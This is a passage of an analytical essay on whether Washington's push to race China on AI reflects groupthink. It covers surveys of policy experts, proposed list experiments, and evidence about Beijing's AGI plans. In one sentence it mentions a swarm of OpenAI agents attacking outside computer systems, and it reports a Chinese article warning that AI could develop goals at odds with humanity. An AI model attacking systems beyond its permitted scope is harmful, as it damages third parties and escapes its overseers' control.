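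Other advocates want to seek an agreement with Beijing before trying to extend the lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development and try to slow China down only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) agree that a deal is needed but would get one by threatening to throttle China. They think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, Washington would have to offer to relax some restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish not to loosen export controls.

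*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan that needs no agreement in advance. One lab would stop its frontier training, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This limits what the lab could lose, though Irving admits that companies seldom act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's response to a pause.

### Whether either side persuaded the other

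Agreement between the two camps would mean more if evidence from one had changed the other's mind. Amodei may be an example. Triolo quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Seven years later, Amodei was arguing for a democratic lead. He now gives the same reasons as the hawks, autocracy and surveillance, so their evidence may have persuaded him. But he could have learned about Xinjiang without them, and by 2024 he was also running a company with Chinese competitors.

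He changed his mind about speed in 2026 because of what AI labs were seeing in their own models, not because of the hawks. According to Leicht and Singer, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development. When safety advocates began asking America to slow down as well as China, most of the support they had shared with the hawks disappeared, which suggests that the two camps had agreed on little beyond the policy itself.

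The Trump administration did take some steps on safety. Besides the incident channel with Beijing, Amodei points to a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. These measures did not reduce the American lead. Bessent still treats the guardrails as separate from the competition with China, so the evidence of danger seems to have persuaded him to accept some precautions but not to reconsider the race.

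## Measuring the pressure to sound hawkish

Some of the apparent agreement about racing China may come from people who privately doubt the case for it. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not privately hold because of social pressure. Like the self-censorship on Janis's list of groupthink symptoms, it is hard to detect in any one person. Researchers can look for it across a profession by asking similar people the same survey questions with and without anonymity.

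The best study of this kind concerns China policy in general. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals and interviewed 55. The paper is a draft from December 2024. Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, was still giving talks on it in March 2026 (Rutgers University, *Under Pressure*, 2026).

### How the study worked

Cerny and Truex compiled a list of 7,841 staff and associates of 102 think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and emailed them between August and October 2023. Of these, 495 took the survey, a response rate of 6.3%. Two-thirds of respondents worked for a think tank or similar body, 43% had government experience and 27% had expertise in East Asia.

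The researchers told a random half of the respondents that their answers were anonymous. They told the other half that researchers at Princeton and the Carter Center could see their answers, and asked them to type in their names. Everyone then answered the same questions about China. Because the split was random, the two groups should have held similar views on average. If the named group gave more hawkish answers, the likely reason would be that people wanted to look tougher when someone could identify them.

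The interviews ran until July 2024 and concentrated on people who knew China policy. Most lasted between 30 and 60 minutes and covered each person's views, how those views compared with other people's, and any pressure they had felt.

### Agreement about Beijing, disagreement about policy

About 86% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of the People's Republic, but they agreed much less about what to do. The table shows the anonymous group's answers, which Cerny and Truex weighted to match the partisan balance of the Washington area.

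| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| Engagement with China was a failure in the long run | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| Without rapid action to contain China, the US and its allies will be in jeopardy | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan against an invasion | 57% | 19% | 24% |
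| The US should restrict Chinese students' access to its universities | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78% | 9% | 13% |

These people were clearly not all hawks. But the statement favouring cooperation, which 78% agreed with, is vague and does not mention AI, so it is weak evidence against the claim that no AI agreement with Beijing is feasible. Someone could agree with the statement and still think that nobody could verify a limit on training powerful models.

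The sample probably leans towards moderate views. Only 31 respondents called themselves Republicans, or 56 counting those who leaned that way, and weighting can't show what the missing Republicans would have said. Hawks may have been less likely to respond because the invitations came from the Carter Center, founded by a Democratic president, and because Cerny and Truex are, by their own account, Democrats associated with less confrontational views.

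### Who felt pressure

At the end of the survey, Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 495 respondents, 108 (21.8%) said yes, 353 said no and 34 refused to answer. Since the question also covered colleagues, some people who said yes may not have felt any pressure themselves. On the other hand, the survey could not reach anyone who had already left the field because of such pressure.

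Of the 75 people who described their experiences, 60 reported pressure to be more hawkish or more critical of China. One wrote of refusing when senior staff at a think tank pressed for wording that made China look more threatening than the respondent believed it was. Another was warned not to look like a "panda-hugger". Direct censorship was unusual, though. More often, the pressure came from seeing who got ahead. One interviewee blamed funders for looking first at whether a researcher can influence policy, which in practice requires good relations with policymakers.

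About 34% of the least confrontational quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16% of the most confrontational quarter. The figure was 17% for Republicans, 24% for Democrats and 27% for independents. Women reported it more often than men, and Asian and Black respondents more often than white ones. Several Chinese Americans told the interviewers that people questioned their loyalty, and one interviewee had received death threats from members of the public.

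In the survey, mid-career respondents reported the most pressure. In the interviews, younger people seemed to feel it most, especially if they hoped to work in government, while nearly all of those close to retirement felt little. This makes sense if the pressure comes from concern about careers. But people with unpopular views may also be quicker to interpret ordinary disagreement as pressure, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

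A minority had felt the opposite pressure. One respondent said people in global development work were tacitly expected to support cooperation with China, and some interviewees recalled that hawks had been the outsiders when Washington favoured free trade with Beijing. People seem to feel pressure to support whatever policy prevails, so hawks could also fall silent if policy changed. According to The Wire China, Truex said Chinese colleagues had told him that a study like this in China would find the same pressure "on steroids", if anyone dared to answer.

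### What changed when people gave their names

In the full sample, giving a name made no clear difference. Named respondents were somewhat more likely to call China an enemy, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Senior people gave colder answers when named, contrary to Cerny and Truex's prediction that junior people would shift most.

The 108 people who had reported pressure did answer more hawkishly when named. They were more likely to call China an enemy, consider its military modernisation a serious threat, want rapid containment, and support defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey experiment.

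This result is only suggestive. Cerny and Truex describe the subgroup analysis as exploratory, meaning they had not planned it in advance. Split evenly, the subgroup's 108 people would form two groups of 54. Answers to the containment question had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a simple comparison of groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is at least about 0.6 points. Estimates of a quarter to half a point are therefore rough. The survey also asked about pressure after people had given their names, which may have made them less willing to admit feeling any. In that case, the named and anonymous halves of the subgroup would contain different kinds of people.

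Dropout is another problem. The anonymous group had 273 members, leaving 222 in the named group, and Cerny and Truex found that people with warmer views of China tended to quit soon after being asked for their names. Losing them would by itself make the named group look more hawkish. Cerny and Truex argue that dropout on balance made their estimates too small, presumably because the people most worried about being identified had quit.

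The lack of an effect in the full sample is also weak evidence, because only the researchers received the names. Signing an article that a future employer may read is much riskier. The result suggests that most respondents would not adjust their answers for two academics, but it does not show what they would do at a congressional hearing.

### Discourse mirroring

Most interviewees thought they could be themselves at work, and few admitted to defending policies they opposed. The less hawkish ones described discourse mirroring more often, which is Cerny and Truex's term for framing advice in the prevailing language of threat so that it will be heard. One interviewee deliberately began by saying that China is a challenge, which they believed, before arguing for a milder approach. Another first reassured officials about protecting national security, because officials would not listen to anyone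 who seemed to dismiss their concerns. Some organisations had stopped using the word "engagement" around Congress. The hawks did not describe needing to soften their language.

Mirroring is honest in the narrow sense that the speaker's recommendation stays the same, but it misleads people who hear only the opening. One interviewee called the result "hawkflation" and guessed that colleagues who were a five out of ten for hawkishness talked about China as if they were a seven.

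If many people do this, each may overestimate how hawkish the others are, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Cerny and Truex suspect that it explains why so many people perceive groupthink in a profession with such varied opinions. They concede that this is hard to prove, and they did not report asking respondents to estimate their colleagues' views, which would have tested it directly.

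Many interviewees rejected the word "groupthink". One argued that it could not describe a city where the right criticised Biden's China policy so heavily and the White House fought with Congress over Taiwan. Another saw a fuzzy consensus of "China bad" at the most general level, but clear divisions over specifics. People argued about the size of an arms package for Taiwan, for example, but hardly ever about whether Taiwan was worth defending. Cerny and Truex tend to agree with this interviewee. They also noticed that people on the edge of the debate were more likely to use the word, so how often it comes up partly reflects who feels excluded.

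Commentators on the study were similarly split. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute told The Wire China that Washington had "a consensus of concern" but no consensus on policy, and pointed to a four-year dispute over American investment in China. Paul Triolo thought the groupthink was real and had spread to technology companies such as Palantir. Both could be right, since the officials behind the chip controls agreed on the aim but argued for months over details.

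### A second survey with a different method

Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, compared groups of people rather than named and anonymous answers. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts were former officials from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, think-tank researchers, and academics. Everyone used a scale from 0 to 6 to rate the threat to American interests from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad.

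The former officials scored it between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than the other three groups, whose averages were close to neutral. Republicans scored it higher than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among the officials. Think-tank researchers who specialised in security were about half a point more worried than those who didn't, while experts on East Asia were 0.3 to 0.4 points less worried than other experts.

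Lin and Ralston also tested whether people would respond to new information. Some respondents read that China's foreign minister had answered criticism of the programme by pointing to debt relief for African countries. Reading this lowered the think-tank researchers' rating by half a point. None of the Chinese messages reassured the former officials. An appeal to fairness that compared the programme with American investment in Africa made the former officials and the public slightly more worried.

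So the think-tank researchers were not simply repeating a fixed line, at least on this subject. The officials' indifference might reflect closed minds, but experienced negotiators have good reason to discount a minister's press conference. The survey can't show whether anyone was hiding doubts, because it didn't compare public and private answers. It also excluded Biden's officials, who designed the chip controls, and it asked about ports in Africa, a very different subject from AGI.

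### Why hawkishness is safe in both parties

In January 2023 the House of Representatives set up a bipartisan Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Fareed Zakaria, a CNN host and Washington Post columnist, wrote that watching its first hearing was like being "transported back to the 1950s", when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists. He described a broad consensus that had become "a classic example of groupthink".

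One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees, who knew the committee well, called this premature. Its members had disagreed a good deal about what to recommend. Others thought the committee's creation marked the high point of groupthink in Washington. Zakaria's evidence was a televised hearing, where politicians have the strongest reasons to sound tough, so it is weak evidence of how the members reasoned in private. The committee has also made specific findings about Chinese AI. In April testimony to the committee, Mahmood (2026) cited its 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek had very probably unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to create R1. That finding concerns how a Chinese company catches up and isn't evidence of what Beijing wants.

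An interviewee told Cerny and Truex that being harsh on China is "a no-lose proposition" for a candidate of either party, because her opponent can't accuse her of giving anything away. Politicians rarely suffer for exaggerating a threat, but may lose their seats if they play down one that turns out to be real. Sceptics also have a harder case to make. Another interviewee recalled the claim that Chinese-built metro cars could be spying devices, and said sceptics can call this unlikely but can't rule it out. They can't rule out a secret Chinese AGI project either, even if they think it unlikely.

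Politicians of both parties make this argument about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that executives and lawmakers at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington conference in March, agreed that the AI race was an existential battle, and that China came up in nearly every session. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centres. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the idea "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, according to Fox News. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a theory, which experts called far-fetched, that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to data centres.

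The safest position to take on China may be changing. The political scientist Daniel Drezner observes that Trump has said little against China since he began the war with Iran, so a Republican who wants a job in the administration may now have less to gain from sounding hawkish. Voters' views of China have softened too. *Popular support* (Zhang, 2025), an article in a Chinese state magazine, cites a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey in which 53% of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40%. Cerny and Truex's data date from 2023, so they don't reflect these changes.

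### The reaction to Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026 Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol on the existential risks of AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese academics: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue challenged the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. He said companies worldwide were competing to build the best safe and reliable model, and proposed joint work on safety standards.

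Critics began attacking Sanders's meeting of American and Chinese scientists on AI before anyone had spoken at it. Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, Particle News reports. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones.

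Some of the criticism was reasonable. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng has ties to it, so neither man is completely independent of Beijing. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, though he thought they were overstated, and objected to bringing a foreign adversary into the discussion. But much of the reaction was about the guests' nationality and the host's loyalty, and very little addressed whether there is a race. A junior researcher who agreed with Xue could easily have concluded it was wiser not to say so.

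Less than five months later, Bessent was saying some of the same things. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the offer Bessent made to Chinese officials in Manhattan four days later. By November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, though he still described them as competing for supremacy.

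Cooperation on safety was therefore open to discussion, but it was more acceptable from a Treasury secretary who also promised to win than from a socialist senator with Chinese guests. Discourse mirroring would predict roughly this, but there are other explanations. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems in the meantime, and governments often reserve for themselves the right to talk to a rival. Sanders also wanted far more than Bessent did. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

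The episode is poor evidence about how many people hide their doubts. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) presents him as breaking with both parties, and a senator with a national following can do that with less risk than most. The question here is how many people with more to lose stayed silent after seeing what happened to him.

### A survey for AI experts

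A version for AI policy would need to include lab policy staff, think-tank researchers, congressional aides, officials and China specialists, with advocates of cooperation as a comparison group. For each of the five claims in the race narrative, respondents would give a probability and then guess their colleagues' average answer. If the guesses were consistently more hawkish than the anonymous answers, that would be good evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

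Several changes would fix weaknesses in "Under Pressure". The organisers should ask about pressure before they assign anyone to a group, with separate questions about the respondent and her colleagues, and about pressure to sound more hawkish and less hawkish. They should also get everyone's agreement to being named before randomly choosing whom to name. People who object would then leave before the groups are formed, so their departure could not make one group more hawkish than the other. But both groups would lack those people, who may be hiding the most.

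Getting a large enough sample is harder. The organisers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point shift on a five-point scale, if answers varied as much as they did in the 2023 survey. At a response rate of 6.3%, that means around 9,500 invitations, probably more than the number of people working on AI strategy in Washington. A sponsor trusted by both hawks and advocates of cooperation might get a much higher response rate.

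Comparing the survey with published work would help tell the possible results apart. If people gave the same answers with and without their names, but their articles sounded more hawkish, the cause would more likely be mirroring than false answers. If the answers, the articles and the guesses about colleagues all matched, the charge that experts hide their dissent would be weaker, though the experts could still have sincerely copied one another's opinions.

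### List experiments

Some people won't trust a promise of anonymity, particularly in a field where everyone knows everyone. A list experiment lets them reveal a view without stating it. Cerny and Truex cite one that researchers used to look for hidden opposition in Russia to the war against Ukraine.

Suppose the organisers give half of the experts, chosen at random, four harmless statements, such as "Congress should hire more engineers". Each expert reports only how many of the four she agrees with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, "China's leaders are not trying to reach AGI first". Say the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.3 must come from the added statement, so about 30% of the experts agree with it, though nobody can tell which ones. If only 10% agreed when asked directly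 under their own names, about 20% of the experts would seem to be hiding that view.

An expert who agrees with all five statements reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one, so the harmless ones should include some that most people accept and some that most reject. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others. The main problem is that the estimate is imprecise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 250 people, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 48%. Cutting the margin to five points would take roughly 3,000 people in each group. In a field as small as AI strategy, a list experiment could detect widespread hidden doubt but would probably miss a modest amount.

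## Comparing how technologists and China specialists read Chinese intentions

Even a perfect survey would measure only what American experts believe about China, and they could all be sincerely mistaken. One way to check the belief is to compare people who draw on different evidence. Technologists are experts on AI itself and know how models improve and what a lab would need to build AGI. China specialists are experts on Chinese politics, policy or industry, and they usually read Chinese and know how Beijing announces and funds its priorities. The claim that China's leaders are trying to build AGI or superintelligence before anyone else would be much stronger if both groups had reached it separately.

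China specialists disagree about whether the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. Several well-known specialists reject the claim, while William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET, who have spent years reading Chinese technical papers, think it is true. Technologists are split too. The technology writer Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, thinks the United States would very likely reach AGI first, because winning is easy "when only one side is racing". Counting how many people in each group hold each view would therefore settle little, and the Chinese evidence deserves a closer look.

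The answer also depends on what "trying" means. Beijing could want the world's strongest AI industry, or pay scientists who hope to build AGI, without making an all-out effort to build it first. Only an all-out effort would make this a race in the sense that American officials usually mean.

### What Beijing's plans contain

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by China's State Council, the country's cabinet, sets a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It tells local governments and ministries to bring AI into farming, factories, schools, elder care and city management. It also calls for better chips, very large computing clusters and research into several kinds of model. As Transformer points out, the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. That omission is some evidence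 against a race, because this is China's most comprehensive AI strategy. But a circular telling local officials how to use AI would be unlikely to mention a secret research project even if one existed.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, its second on the subject after one in October 2018. According to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI". He asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and software, and for AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also warned of unprecedented risks that would require monitoring and emergency plans. The summary contains no reference to AGI. Xi plainly wants China to be ahead, but his words would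 fit a goal of superiority in chips and industrial robots just as well as a goal of building AGI first.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, sets priorities until 2030. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One sentence in the plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, and ends by proposing to explore development paths for general AI. One English translation says "actively exploring", but the Chinese text quoted in a forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". A commenter there noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

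In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, compares the plan with the government's work report for 2026. The work report, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. She infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent.

Costigan thinks the planners come closest to mentioning AGI in the phrase about development paths, but in a box on brain science they also propose to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This supports Hannas, who has long argued that China is looking for routes to AGI other than large language models. The proposal appears in a long list of scientific projects, alongside nuclear fusion, a deep-sea station and defence against asteroids, so it is evidence of a research programme and not of a national priority.

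### The Chinese term for AGI

The planners use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase could refer to AI that matches human intelligence or to AI useful in many industries. Costigan and Transformer favour the second reading.

Hannas and his CSET colleague Huey-Meei Chang disagree. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, a magazine about Asia, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that Chinese writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. Those writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel had popularised as "AGI". Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, but worried that people would misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI".

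This is good evidence about how scientists use the term, though officials may use it more loosely. In the Five-Year Plan the stronger meaning seems more likely, since nobody would need to explore paths to general-purpose models that already exist. The 2017 AI plan is harder to interpret because the phrase appears in an item about mathematical models and theory. Some readers cite it as an early goal of building AGI, and others as a reference to general-purpose methods. Translating the phrase correctly wouldn't settle the main question, however, because even on the stronger reading the planners of 2026 promised only to explore paths to AGI.

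### Money, chips and secrecy

Actions may be better evidence than plans, because an all-out effort would be expensive. The Chinese state and its banks are spending heavily. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment. Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's forum that bank loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. This money is spread over many companies, as one would expect from an industrial policy, whereas a crash programme would put much more of it in one place.

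Beijing is also pooling computing power, though this is less of a crash programme than it sounds. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the same forum that local governments built too many data centres, often without enough demand. Officials now want a national network that sends work to the idle ones. They also want more organisations to use large cloud companies, because only about 28% of computing in China runs on the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States. A network of scattered data centres is poorly suited to training a frontier model, which takes a huge number of chips working closely together. The planners' proposal to study ultra-large computing clusters is more relevant. If the government built one and reserved it for a single lab, that would be strong evidence of a race.

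Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have said publicly that they want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Their budgets are small for that goal. Transformer reports that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The companies' goals are also weak evidence of Beijing's policy, only slightly better than an American lab's goals would be of White House policy. The Chinese state has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but it has let them pursue AGI without making it a national target.

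Chinese authorities have told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, according to a Reuters report that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites. This looks like preparation for a race, since a government guarding an AGI project would do it, but so would a government that feared for its executives' safety after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request in 2018.

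In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A country in an all-out race would be more likely to stop its labs from publishing their best work. Rendall and colleagues, writing that month, also saw less secrecy and control over technology in AI than in the nuclear arms race. The draft does show that Beijing considers AI worth protecting, and stricter final rules would weaken the case that China is not in an all-out race.

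### The case that China is not racing

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has the simplest explanation for this evidence. He told Transformer that the Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals" over the next five years. AI+ fits that habit, as did the government's earlier plan to spread the internet through the economy. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies made countries richer as they spread, and nobody won by developing them first.

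In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan similarly describes Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Graham Webster of Stanford says Americans tell a heroic story in which one lab reaches AGI and humanity enters a new era. He sees little of that "messianic narrative" in China.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, offers a more practical reason. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense for them. But China has a strong industrial base, plenty of data from particular industries and many mid-level engineers, which all help it apply AI. This may be the best explanation of China's present strategy, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a country that isn't racing for lack of chips might start once it has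 them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the broadest argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But where a story comes from is weak evidence about whether it is true, and Americans have more reason than most people to look for a Chinese AGI project.

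Ó hÉigeartaigh gives better evidence about China itself in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article written with the China researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China. The article reports that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and they thought China was keen to cooperate on AI risks.

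### The case that China is racing, or soon will be

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a 2025 paper from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the most direct case that AGI is Chinese state policy. It describes local programmes. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai named five areas of AGI research.

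People who read only the national plans would miss these programmes. Chinese leaders often let local governments try out a policy before adopting it nationally, so the mention of general AI in the 2026 plan could be the next step.

The article's argument is much weaker on national policy. It treats the AI+ targets as goals linked to AGI, although the State Council's targets count devices and agents in use. It also takes Xi's wish to win superiority as tacit support for AGI. If general talk about AI leadership counts as evidence of an AGI goal, almost any ambitious AI policy would confirm the theory. The article also quotes the Chinese phrase for general AI from the 2017 plan, but later suggests that policy at the time avoided the phrase.

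Hannas and his colleagues have the stronger case because they rely on what Chinese scientists are doing. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* describes peer-reviewed Chinese papers on reasoning, creativity, common sense and even awareness and motivation, and concludes that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, add that top state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI in which AI learns by acting in the world. That approach has support from Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing institute, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Both think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

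If Hannas is right, people who watch for giant data centres may be watching for the wrong thing, because a Chinese effort to build AGI through brain science or robots might need fewer chips and look like ordinary research. But governments fund many kinds of ambitious research, and scientists everywhere describe their work in terms that funders like. The papers show that serious work on building AGI is under way somewhere in China, though they are weaker evidence that the country's leaders are determined to build it first.

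R. David Edelman told Brookings that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America. In the same conversation, he said the Chinese government was chasing applications while American labs chased AGI. His view is compatible with Chan's if the race China cares about is for industrial strength.

### What changed in 2026

By late 2026 it was harder to argue that Chinese leaders did not take very powerful AI seriously. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of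 policy, and some Chinese readers understood "intelligence explosion" more loosely as a burst of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

Chinese companies have also begun to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the process that American hawks think could make a short lead decisive. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

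The *Qiushi* article weakens one argument on each side. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could say in 2025 that Beijing's advisers doubted AGI was close, but that argument is less secure now. Leopold Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predicted that China would respond to powerful AI with an all-out effort, yet the first prominent sign of alarm was a warning about losing control. However, a government can fear a technology and still race to build it, as Washington does.

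Other signs from the autumn are weaker. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the September agreement between Trump and Xi included a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry then said it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). That was a polite diplomatic answer and offers little evidence about research policy. The same week, VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described Chinese officials as still focused on domestic AI use that they can monitor and steer.

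### How far silence should move a reader

Chinese leaders have never publicly set a goal of reaching AGI first. Their silence is evidence against a race if it is more likely without a race than with one, even though hawks can fairly answer that a government racing in secret would also keep quiet.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a hidden race. She thinks Beijing would stay silent with probability 0.4 if it were racing and 0.9 if it weren't. (The second figure is below 1 because a government that wasn't racing might still boast that it was.) By Bayes' rule, the chance of a race given silence is

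(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65,

or about 31%. The silence should reduce her belief considerably but leave a race quite possible. The table shows what happens with other starting beliefs and other views of Chinese secrecy, keeping the 0.9 fixed.

| Belief in a race beforehand | If a racing Beijing would rarely stay silent (0.1) | If it might well stay silent (0.4) | If it would usually stay silent (0.8) |
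|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 80% | 31% | 64% | 78% |

The right figure for secrecy is debatable. Beijing has to tell thousands of local officials and companies what it wants, and it usually does so in public plans, so a secret national effort would be hard to run. But it has stopped talking about an ambition before. After an industrial plan called Made in China 2025 alarmed Washington, the premier left it out of his annual report in 2019.

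A reader should also avoid treating each document that doesn't mention a race as separate evidence. A government that wanted to hide a race would keep it out of every document, so a second and third add very little to the first. Applying the same calculation to all three would lower a 50% belief too far, to 8%.

Evidence that is hard to fake can change her belief more. Suppose she sees no sign that Beijing is concentrating chips in one project, and thinks there would be a 0.95 chance of seeing none if China were not racing. If she believes AGI requires enormous numbers of chips, she might put the chance of seeing none during a race at 0.2, which would lower her belief in a race from 31% to about 9%. If she thinks Hannas may be right about other routes to AGI, she might put that chance at 0.7, which would lower her belief only to about 25%. These figures are invented, but they show how two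 careful people could disagree about the same data centres. Much of the argument between specialists is about what a Chinese race would look like, and technologists could help answer that question.

### What each group tends to miss

China specialists depend heavily on public texts, which leaders write partly for foreign readers. Interviews help, but few Chinese officials would reveal a secret programme to an American researcher. Hawks also point out that many specialists once expected trade and contact to make China more liberal. That mistake is a stronger reason to discount their hopes about Beijing's good will than to doubt their reading of an industrial plan, which requires different skills.

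Some specialists have also underestimated AI. In March 2026 Costigan wrote that rejecting the possibility of AGI was "almost as extreme as insisting we're on the brink of it". By November *AI 2027* had sharply shortened its forecasts, and the view that AGI was on the brink no longer looked extreme. A specialist who assumes that AGI is distant may see a vague phrase in a five-year plan as proof of patience, when the planners may have written it before they understood how fast the technology was moving.

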